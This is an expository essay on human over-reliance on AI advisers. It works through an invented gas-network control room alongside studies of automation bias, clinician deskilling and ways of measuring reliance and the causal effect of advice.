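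*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which displays of certainty changed how much people relied on AI. It adds that reliable measures of certainty are harder to calculate for large language models than for earlier predictive systems. A control room that buys an adviser built on a language model should therefore test whether predictions marked "90% sure" are correct nine times in ten.

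### Time pressure and deciding first

Even a quick check requires spare time. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may accept a system's output without verifying it when a task demands more thought than they have time or capacity for. The invented control room handles fewer than five events an hour on average, so spending two minutes checking each "dismiss" recommendation would take about a seventh of the time at one desk staffed around the clock. But a storm that sets off fifty events in an hour could leave too little time for those checks.

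Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more frequent. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the pathologists in Rosbach's study abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate no more often under time pressure than without it, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates got much worse. An evaluator who counted only how many wrong recommendations they followed would have missed this.

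One way to keep operators thinking is to have them record a decision before they see the advice. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, suggests that this is not enough by itself. Participants in a game had to decide whether to cooperate with another player. They first judged from the other player's record how likely that player was to cooperate, then some received advice. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The experiment shows that many people will still abandon their own view after forming it, but it doesn't measure how much deciding first helps, because every participant formed a judgement first.

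Jovchevski and colleagues favour a more demanding version, the *reflection machine*, which asks the operator why the adviser might have made a recommendation or what else could explain the signal. The evidence they cite suggests that such questions can encourage reflection, but it does not show that operators make fewer errors. They accept that the method does not suit decisions that must be made within seconds, and that answering the questions could become another routine. The method may also be least helpful to the operators most prone to over-reliance, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people less inclined to effortful thinking are more likely to over-rely on AI.

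### Who answers for the decision

Skitka and colleagues tested accountability in 2000. Jovchevski and colleagues report that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who had to answer only for a separate tracking task or for nothing. Accountability therefore reduces these errors only if it covers the work in which they occur.

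Applying this to a control room is difficult because real faults are rare and luck affects the results. An operator may dismiss alarms carelessly for a year without missing anything serious. A company could instead hold operators accountable for how they reach a decision, but a log of opened screens would not be enough. Asking operators to write down which reading supports their decision would better test whether they had taken it in, and would take perhaps half a minute per event. Nobody in the experiments described here tried this.

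Accountability can also increase deference. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were especially reliable. They still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the professional risk of their decisions. An operator who must write a page to justify overriding the adviser, but can agree with one click, has a similar incentive to defer. Requiring the same brief justification for either choice would remove that incentive.

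Operators also need the power to act on their doubts. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Holding operators accountable does little good if they are too busy to check properly or if only a manager can authorise a crew.

### Whether deference is a mistake

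An operator who follows advice without checking it may be behaving sensibly if the adviser is usually right and checking takes time. Merritt and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Manzey thought it might be rational to pay less attention to a highly reliable aid. Similarly, a pathologist who has looked at the evidence but is unsure of their estimate may have good reason to prefer the answer of a system that has done well before.

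Jovchevski and colleagues accept much of this. They think deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot check, or cannot check in a reasonable time. They also do not count an operator as biased if the operator could not practically have obtained the contrary evidence. But they deny that deference becomes rational merely because operators lack confidence in their own judgement. In their view, trust is excessive when people rely on a system more than its abilities warrant, regardless of how confident they are in themselves.

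Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with irregular incomes, but follows the rating anyway because the system has generally been accurate. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they would call it biased, because the officer had a specific reason to trust the system less in this case.

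The example is more convincing than the general argument, because the officer knows where the system is weak. Someone who follows an adviser that is right 95% of the time, and cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, will be wrong 5% of the time even with perfectly calibrated trust. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 cases in which pathologists switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one as strong automation bias. In another 29 cases, deferring to the same system corrected a mistake. To call the 38 wrong switches irrational, one would need to show that the pathologists could have told the two groups of cases apart.

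Jovchevski and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that, where lives are at stake, a person remains in charge so that somebody weighs the facts of the particular case. The fact that the system is usually right does not by itself justify a decision to someone the decision harmed, because it doesn't show that the advice was right in their case. Operators may still follow the advice, but only after considering whether it fits the case.

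The invented control room can serve as a test of both positions, because its adviser is already right on about 95% of events. Suppose that 20 of the 800 real faults are ruptures, and that the adviser recommends "dismiss" for all of them. It also misses 60 other faults, so its total is still 80. Without advice, operators still miss one in five ruptures and one in five other faults. Suppose also that missing an ordinary fault is as bad as 20 needless crew visits, and missing a rupture is as bad as 1,000. Like the ruptures, 380 harmless events involve a large pressure drop, and the adviser recommends "dismiss" for these too. Operators could copy the adviser, ignore it, or copy it except on those 400 large drops, which they would judge for themselves.

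| Invented control room, one year | Events judged correctly | Ruptures missed | Other faults missed | Needless visits | Total cost of errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy the adviser | 94.9% | 20 | 60 | 1,960 | 23,160 |
| Ignore the adviser | 89.8% | 4 | 156 | 3,920 | 11,040 |
| Copy it except on large pressure drops | 94.8% | 4 | 60 | 1,998 | 7,198 |

Of the three policies, copying the adviser is the most accurate and the most expensive. Ignoring it altogether would be cheaper if a missed rupture costs more than about 243 crew visits. The best policy is to defer on nearly everything but judge the large pressure drops independently, which would take only about 13 hours a year at two minutes each.

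The case for rational deference therefore holds for most events in this control room, but 95% accuracy does not justify deferring on all of them. Operators who know only that figure could reasonably copy the adviser, and the company would be at fault for not finding out where it fails. Once the company has told them about the large pressure drops, they are in the loan officer's position, and the criticism by Jovchevski and colleagues applies to them if they keep copying the adviser.

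The effort of checking also does not explain some of the experimental results. Manzey's 11 students had already taken the time to open the readings, so following the diagnosis saved them little. In Klingbeil's game, advice changed people's decisions when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but not significantly when it was labeled as coming from an expert.

### Skills that fade without practice

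Having operators judge the large pressure drops independently works only if they stay good at it. An operator who follows the adviser on 99% of events gets little practice, and Bainbridge predicted that unused skills would fade. Most of the direct evidence that this happens with AI advice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctor watches a moving image for something rare, much as an operator does, but each examination lasts minutes and the doctor also steers the camera.

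*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths, then used it on some days and not others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to allow for doctors getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

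Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, both of which strongly affect the chance of finding an adenoma.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the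 camera.

The results for examinations with AI also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, below the 28.4% rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. If doctors had only become worse at working unaided, the rate with AI should probably have exceeded the original rate. The shortfall could be due to chance, but it suggests that fewer patients in the second period may have had adenomas.

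The decline was also uneven. Detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates, as it would if those rates were high partly by luck. The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites only this study as direct evidence of deskilling. In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating.

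Pedersen and colleagues did not find the same decline in their Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth that looked 5 millimetres or larger by eye. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after AI was removed was no better than their rate before they had it.

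The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Budzyń's doctors were also still using AI on some days and working unaided on others, whereas Pedersen's had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less actively on days without the AI. A control room would then be most at risk when an adviser in regular use suddenly fails.

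van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters in response to Budzyń's study, argue that losing practice at a task isn't necessarily harmful. Doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may expose more of the bowel or judge the growths better. The danger comes when they can no longer manage without the tool. The letter proposes regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Both proposals are sensible, but neither study tested how many such periods doctors would need. In a control room, simulation would be the safer choice where hiding good advice could cause a missed fault.

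### Showing advice only where it helps

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that hospitals should prioritize trainees and early-career doctors, because the AI helped less experienced doctors and had no clear effect on experienced ones. A control room could likewise offer advice only to the operators it helps, although newer operators also have the most to lose if advice replaces practice.

A control room could also choose which types of recommendation to show. In the invented room, the adviser might display only "act" recommendations and never "dismiss". Suppose again that operators respond as Lyell's medical students did, and that showing no advice leaves their own judgement unchanged. They would still catch the 120 extra faults they catch because of the adviser's flags, and they would avoid the 36 misses that its "dismiss" recommendations cause, catching 760 faults in total instead of 724.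 But they would also make about 1,060 needless visits that correct "dismiss" recommendations would have prevented. That is about 29 visits for each additional fault caught, which is too many if missing a fault is as bad as making 20 needless visits, but well worth it if the fault is a rupture.

The weak point is the assumption about silence. Operators who learn that the adviser displays a message whenever it detects a possible fault will soon take a blank screen to mean "dismiss", and some of the 36 misses will return.

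## Measure how far operators follow the advice, and whether they should

Before a company hides some recommendations or retrains its operators, it needs to know how far they follow the advice now. The table starts with the measures that need only the records most control rooms already keep.

| Measure | Formula | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions made with advice | Advice and final decisions |
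| Override rate | Recommendations the operator refuses ÷ recommendations shown | Advice and final decisions |
| Switch rate | First decisions the operator changes to match the advice ÷ first decisions that disagree with it | A decision before the advice appears, and one after |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Numerical estimates before and after the advice |
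| Checking rate | Recommendations the operator checks before deciding ÷ recommendations shown | A timed log of screens opened, and a list of the readings that would expose an error |
| Response to planted errors | Share of planted errors followed − share of the same mistakes made without advice | Recommendations known to be wrong, and a comparison group without advice |

Researchers have not settled on one measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported the agreement rate, and eight reported how often people changed their first decision. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or online workers, so there are few published figures to compare control room operators with.

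### Agreement and override rates

The agreement rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because two decision-makers who are both usually right will usually agree. In the invented gas-network control room, operators and adviser agree on 34,304 of the 40,000 events, or 85.8%, even when the screen hides the advice. An operator who dismissed every event without looking would agree with the adviser 93.3% of the time.

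Suppose operators now see the advice and follow it in half of the 5,696 events where they would otherwise disagree with it, regardless of whether it is right. Agreement rises from 85.8% to 92.9%. The rise is more informative than the level because dividing it by the largest possible rise, (92.9 − 85.8) ÷ (100 − 85.8), gives the share of those events in which operators followed the advice, which is one half. This calculation needs a period in which the adviser runs but operators can't see its advice. It also assumes that the events in both periods are alike and that nobody reacts against the advice.

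Even a correct agreement rate is a poor measure of decision quality. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) considers a person who follows 70% of the recommendations of a system that is right 70% of the time. Every decision is correct if the person rejects exactly the wrong recommendations, but accuracy falls to 40% if they reject only correct ones. By the same reasoning, 92.9% agreement with the invented adviser is compatible with any accuracy from 87.8% to 98.0%.

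Matching the agreement rate to the adviser's accuracy is a poor target. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, an operator who follows 70% of its recommendations without being able to tell good from bad will be right 58% of the time, whereas one who follows all of them will be right 70% of the time.

When there are only two options, the override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, which is 7.1% here. It is more useful when an evaluator splits it by whether the advice was right, though this is possible only for events whose true cause the control room eventually learns. The invented operators follow half of the advice they disagree with, regardless of its quality, yet they override 45% of wrong recommendations and only 5% of correct ones. This gap arises because their own decisions are usually right, so they disagree with wrong advice more often. Operators who never read the advice would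 show an even larger gap, appearing to override 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. A gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that operators can spot the adviser's errors.

### Responding to an alarm and trusting its absence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, separates two behaviours that a single agreement rate combines. *Compliance* is acting when the system raises an alarm. *Reliance*, which he defines more narrowly than we do here, is not acting when it raises no alarm. An operator can do a lot of one and little of the other. Complying with a false alarm wastes a visit, while relying on the system when it misses a fault leaves that fault undetected.

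In the invented control room, three groups of operators could have the same agreement rate and very different results:

| Invented control room, one year | Agreement | Faults missed | False actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice hidden | 85.8% | 160 | 3,920 |
| Operators follow half of all advice they disagree with | 92.9% | 120 | 2,940 |
| They follow all such "act" advice and a quarter of such "dismiss" advice | 92.9% | 32 | 4,760 |
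| They follow no such "act" advice and three-quarters of such "dismiss" advice | 92.9% | 208 | 1,120 |

An evaluator should therefore report separately how often operators act after an "act" recommendation and how often they dismiss after a "dismiss" one. For the operators who follow half, those rates are 64% and 95%, up from 29% and 90% with the advice hidden. The overall rate mostly reflects the 95% because the adviser recommends "dismiss" 14 times as often as "act".

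### Sensitivity and decision threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell a fault from a harmless event from how readily they act. It treats each event as giving the operator some amount of evidence for a fault. The operator acts when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence from faults and the average evidence from harmless events, measured in standard deviations:

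*d*′ = *z*(share of faults acted on) − *z*(share of harmless events acted on)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The threshold, *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. A higher *c* means the operator demands more evidence before acting. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for faults and harmless events. An evaluator should check this assumption before relying on results to two decimal places.

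Without advice, the invented operators act on 80% of faults and 10% of other events, so their sensitivity (*d*′) is 2.12 and their threshold (*c*) is 0.22. When they follow half of the advice they disagree with, they act on 85% of faults and 7.5% of other events. Their sensitivity rises to 2.48, below the adviser's 2.93, and their threshold hardly changes. Unaided operators could also catch 85% of faults by acting more readily, but they would act needlessly about 5,400 times a year, compared with 2,940 with the advice.

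Operators can become more sensitive and still miss more faults. Those in the last row of the table have a higher *d*′ with advice (2.55) than without it, but they miss 48 more faults because their threshold has risen to 0.63.

The theory also gives a standard for using advice well: the advice should move the operator's threshold for acting. Suppose that missing a fault is as bad as 20 needless visits, and that the adviser's errors are independent of the operator's. After a "dismiss" recommendation, the odds against a fault are about 466 to 1, so the operator should act only on readings at least 23 times as likely to come from a fault as from a harmless event. After an "act" recommendation, the odds against a fault are 2.7 to 1, so the operator should act unless the readings are more than seven times as likely to come from a harmless event as from a fault. An operator who stops looking at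 the readings after "dismiss" has in effect set a threshold that no reading could pass.

### How an average gain hides harm

When operators follow half of the recommendations they disagree with, missed faults fall from 160 to 120 and false actions from 3,920 to 2,940, a quarter fewer of each. The reduction of 40 missed faults is a net figure. The operators catch 72 faults they would have missed, because they follow half of the 144 correct "act" recommendations they disagree with. They also miss 32 they would have caught, because they follow half of the 64 wrong "dismiss" recommendations they disagree with. A manager who saw only the totals would be pleased and would not know about these 32 misses.

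Those 32 make up more than a quarter of the faults still missed, and operators missed all of them because they deferred to the advice. If missing one of the 32 does on average more than 2.25 times as much damage as missing one of the 72, the advice has increased the total damage from missed faults, even though it has reduced their number. That could easily happen if the adviser is weakest on a rare and dangerous kind of fault, such as the ruptures considered earlier.

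If operators saw only the "act" recommendations and judged everything else for themselves, they would recover all 32 faults, but they would make about 58 more needless visits for each fault recovered.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can mislead. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

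### First decisions and numerical estimates

To find the operators behind the 72 and the 32, an evaluator has to know what they would have decided without the advice. Many experiments therefore ask for a decision, show the advice and then allow a change. Researchers report the result in different ways. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which would be 7.1% in the invented control room. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases in which person and system disagree, which gives 50%. This second measure is better for comparing control rooms, because it does not fall merely when operators and adviser agree more often.

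Asking people to decide before they see the advice may change the behaviour an evaluator wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may stick to their first answer, and that many workplaces never ask for an answer before showing the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who answered before seeing the advice were not clearly more or less accurate than those who saw it immediately. This result is mildly reassuring, but two groups can be equally accurate while following the advice to different extents.

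When operators estimate a quantity, the *weight of advice* measures how far they move towards the adviser's figure. If an operator estimates a leak at 40 cubic metres an hour, the adviser says 70 and the operator settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or one-third.

The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. An operator who starts at 69 and ends at 72 after advice of 70 has a weight of 3. Researchers often cut such values back to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues note that this can pull the average towards the middle and hide how strongly people reacted. They describe an alternative that divides the size of the operator's change by that change plus the remaining distance from the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. If the advice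 was 70, an operator who moved away from it, from 40 to 10, would score one-third, the same as one who moved from 40 to 50.

The best weight to give advice, meaning how far to move towards it, depends on the operator's and adviser's errors. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners estimating cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54%. If the operator and adviser are unbiased and make independent errors, the best weight is half when they are equally accurate and four-fifths when the operator's typical error is twice the adviser's. In the second case, an operator who moves halfway is relying on the advice too little.

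### Checking behaviour and planted errors

Interface logs can show whether operators looked for evidence, which counts of final decisions cannot. To use the logs this way, an expert has to list beforehand which readings would expose a wrong recommendation. But Manzey's experiment showed that operators can open every one of those readings and still miss the error. Logs can also undercount checks, because an operator who glances at a permanently displayed gauge leaves no record.

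An operator with a low checking rate is not necessarily complacent. Suppose all 20 ruptures in the invented control room occur among 400 large pressure drops. An operator who checked only those 400 drops would examine every rupture while checking about 1% of "dismiss" recommendations. Another operator might check a random 10% and look ten times as diligent, but examine only about two of the ruptures. An evaluator should compare checking rates across kinds of event, taking into account how often the adviser is wrong about each kind and how serious an error would be.

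Planting errors in the advice directly tests how operators respond when it is wrong, because the evaluator knows the right answer. Pharmer and colleagues did this in their ship experiments, and a gas company could do the same with simulated events before the adviser goes live. Unlike those experiments, the company's test would need a comparison group without advice.

With so few operators and planted errors, such a test can give only a rough estimate. If each of the 24 invented operators received one planted error and six followed it, the rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%. Planting more errors would narrow that range but would also teach operators to expect them. Each operator meets about three wrong "dismiss" recommendations a year in ordinary work, so adding one a month would raise the total to about 15. The planted errors should also resemble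 the adviser's real ones, because operators who catch a glaring contradiction may still follow wrong advice about a faint leak.

### The table of first decisions and advice

All these measures describe what operators do. To judge whether they should have done it, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, sort events by whether the first decision was right and whether the advice was right. The operators who follow half of the advice they disagree with would produce this table:

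| First decision | Advice | Events | After seeing the advice |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Right | Right | 34,092 | All stay right |
| Right | Wrong | 1,828 | 914 stay right; 914 become wrong (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 3,868 | 1,934 become right; 1,934 stay wrong (under-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 212 | All stay wrong |

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first decisions that operators correct when the advice is right, here 1,934 ÷ 3,868. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first decisions that they keep when the advice is wrong, here 914 ÷ 1,828. Both are 50%, and a perfect operator would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues leave out events on which operator and adviser agree from the start, because these events don't show whether the operator relied on the advice or on their own judgment. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of their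 22 studies, counts every wrong recommendation followed as over-reliance. Here, it would also count the 212 events that the operators would have got wrong anyway.

The two scores can move in opposite directions, so averaging them would be a mistake. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples made people better at accepting correct advice (relative AI reliance) than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But they also made people worse at rejecting wrong advice (relative self-reliance) than no explanation did.

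The scores also count every event equally, which is a weakness in a control room. The operator is right and the adviser wrong on 1,828 events, but only 64 of these are real faults. If operators followed the wrong advice on all 64 instead of half, they would miss twice as many of these faults, but relative self-reliance would fall only from 50% to 48%. An evaluator should calculate the scores for faults and harmless events separately.

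In Schemmer's table, operators are also scored against the correct answer, which may have become known only later. An operator who follows wrong advice counts as over-relying even if every available reading supported that advice. Schemmer and colleagues accept that people cannot detect errors that follow no pattern, so they do not expect perfect scores. They call reliance appropriate if person and system together outperform either alone. The invented operators fail that test because they are right on 92.4% of events with advice, while the adviser alone is right on 94.9%.

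### The best possible decision

Guo and colleagues use the results of an ideal decision-maker as the benchmark, instead of hindsight. This decision-maker sees the operator's own judgement, the advice and the details of the event, and knows how often the operator and the advice are each right in such circumstances. It does not know the truth about the particular event, and can only choose between the operator's judgement and the advice. Operators over-rely on the advice if they follow it in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would.

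How often operators should follow advice they disagree with depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a needless visit. In the invented control room, if a missed fault is as bad as 20 needless visits, the best policy based only on the operator's and adviser's recommendations is to copy the adviser. Operators who follow the advice in half of disagreements then rely on it too little. If a missed fault is as bad as 100 needless visits, the best policy is to act whenever either the operator or the adviser would. That means following the advice in only 33% of disagreements, so the same operators rely on it too much. The best policy changes when a missed fault is as bad as about 58 needless visits.

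| Missing a fault is as bad as 100 visits | Advice followed in disagreements | Faults missed | False actions | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Operators who follow half | 50% | 120 | 2,940 | 14,940 |
| Copy the adviser | 100% | 80 | 1,960 | 9,960 |
| Best policy that still follows half | 50% | 32 | 4,760 | 7,960 |
| Best policy | 33% | 16 | 5,684 | 7,284 |

The operators' loss, measured in visits, is 7,656 above the lowest possible. Only 676 of these visits come from following the advice too often, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The other 6,980 come from following it on the wrong events, which they call *discrimination loss*. Telling these operators to trust the adviser less would therefore do little good, but it would help a lot to tell them to give its "act" recommendations more weight than its "dismiss" ones.

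Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that reliance was higher than ideal, but found that this reduced performance only slightly, and that most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their judgments too, so training them in when to override the AI could not have helped much.

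The benchmark assumes that operators form their own judgement and also read the advice. Its ideal decision-maker has in effect studied a full record of the operator's and the adviser's errors, which an operator in the adviser's first week does not have. A gap between operators and the benchmark therefore measures how much better information, displays or training might improve decisions, and is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

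The benchmark is also hard to calculate from detailed readings, because no two events are quite alike. Treating each event as its own category assumes the ideal decision-maker knows every outcome, which sets the benchmark too high. Grouping similar events avoids this but loses detail, which sets the benchmark too low. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating the benchmark both ways, so that the true value lies between the two results.

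### Trust questionnaires

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so asking operators how much they trust the adviser, though far easier, doesn't measure how much they rely on it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

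How much people say they trust or rely on automation is only weakly linked to how much they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its advice, and explained only about 18% of the variation. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it. When experimenters changed how reliable the automation was, trust changed more than twice as much as behaviour did. A company could therefore improve its adviser, see trust ratings rise and wrongly conclude that operators were using it much more.

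Even a perfect correlation would not show whether operators follow the adviser on the right events, because the rating covers the adviser as a whole. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may place high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

Performance scores can't replace a measure of reliance either. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose a *dependency ratio*, the system's performance alone divided by the performance of person and system together. They have tested it only in simulation, and say that a value above 1 means the pair performs worse than the system alone. In the invented control room, the ratio would be 1.00 for operators who copied every recommendation, 1.03 for those who followed half of the advice they disagreed with, and 1.06 for those who ignored the advice altogether. As a measure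 of reliance, it would rank the groups in reverse, with those who ignored the advice as the most reliant.

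## Define the effect of the advice, and see why operating records do not show it

A company could measure reliance perfectly and still not know whether its adviser prevents failures. The effect of the advice depends on both what happened and what would have happened without the advice. Operating records contain every alarm, decision and failure, but they cover only what happened.

### The effect in symbols

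Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set out a compact notation for this problem. They used it to analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw computer-generated bail recommendations in a randomly chosen part of the cases. In a control room, the notation describes each event with four quantities:

- *Z* is 1 if the screen shows the advice and 0 if it hides it.
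- *A* is the advice itself, 1 for "act" and 0 for "dismiss". The adviser produces it whether or not the screen shows it.
- *D*(*Z*) is the operator's decision, again 1 for acting and 0 for dismissing. *D*(1) is the decision with the advice shown, and *D*(0) is the decision with it hidden.
- *Y*(*D*) is the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 for none. *Y*(1) is what would follow if the operator acted, and *Y*(0) is what would follow if the operator dismissed the event.

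The effect of the advice on one event is *Y*(*D*(1)) − *Y*(*D*(0)). It is −1 if the advice prevents a failure, +1 if it causes one and 0 if it makes no difference. Its average over many events is the effect on the failure rate.

Suppose that in the invented gas-network control room every real fault leads to a failure unless the operator acts, and that acting always prevents the failure. For operators who follow half of the advice they disagree with, the effect of the advice is −1 for each of the 72 faults they catch because of it, +1 for each of the 32 they miss because of it, and 0 for each of the other 39,896 events. The effects sum to −40, or one fewer failure per 1,000 events.

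Events on which the adviser recommends "act" fail more often than events on which it recommends "dismiss" because more of the "act" events are real faults. The difference in failure rates is therefore not the effect of the advice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that advice can affect the outcome only by changing the decision. In the bail trial, this meant that arrested people must not learn whether the judge had seen a recommendation. A gas company would break the assumption if its adviser also told the repair crew where to dig, because the crew might then stop the leak sooner even when the operator's decision stayed the same. The assumption can also fail if the advice leads an operator to act twenty minutes earlier, because *D* is the same but the outcome may be better. An evaluator should therefore define "act" to include a time limit.

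The notation also assumes that showing advice on one event leaves decisions on other events unchanged. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this, because people prefer to decide consistently and may ignore advice they see only occasionally.

### Name the comparison

The claim that the adviser reduced missed faults is incomplete unless it states what the adviser is being compared with. Suppose that before the launch, a second operator in the invented control room reviewed doubtful dismissals, and that the company ended this review to pay for the adviser. The room missed 110 faults a year with the review and now misses 120 with the advice.

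| Invented control room, one year | Faults missed under the alternative | Faults missed with advice shown | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old practice, with the second operator's review | 110 | 120 | 10 more |
| Today's operators with the advice hidden | 160 | 120 | 40 fewer |
| The adviser alone | 80 | 120 | 40 more |

All three differences are correct. The comparison with the old practice helps judge whether the company should have made the change. Hiding the advice from today's operators would show whether to keep displaying it, now that the reviewer is gone. The comparison with the adviser alone helps judge whether to keep a person in the decision, though a count of missed faults cannot settle that alone if the adviser cannot detect ruptures.

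A vendor will naturally choose the middle row. That comparison also needs a date, because operators who have used advice for a year may have lost some of their skill, as Budzyń's Polish endoscopists perhaps did. Operators who have lost skill may perform worse with the advice hidden today than if they had never received it.

In the bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge alone, the judge with recommendations and the recommendations alone. The judge made wrong decisions about as often with the recommendations as without them. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, with or without them, when the outcome was missing a court date or committing a new violent crime. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble without it. The algorithm never decided a case in the trial, so the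 researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for its performance, but the limits were narrow enough to support that conclusion.

### Changes that arrive with the adviser

Most companies will compare the year after the launch with the year before it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, warn that other policy changes and general trends can bias such comparisons. A launch makes other changes more likely, because managers reorganising a control room tend to make all their changes at once.

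Suppose the invented company retrains its operators in the month it switches on the adviser, and catches rise from 640 to 680 a year. If the training alone would have raised them to 670, the advice accounts for only 10 of the 40 extra catches. One sign of this problem is that operators also improve on events the adviser doesn't cover, or on nights when it is out of service. Another is that the improvement starts on the date of the training instead of the date of the launch. If the training took place on launch day and dealt only with events the adviser covers, neither sign appears, and nothing in the records can separate the effect of the training from the effect of the advice.

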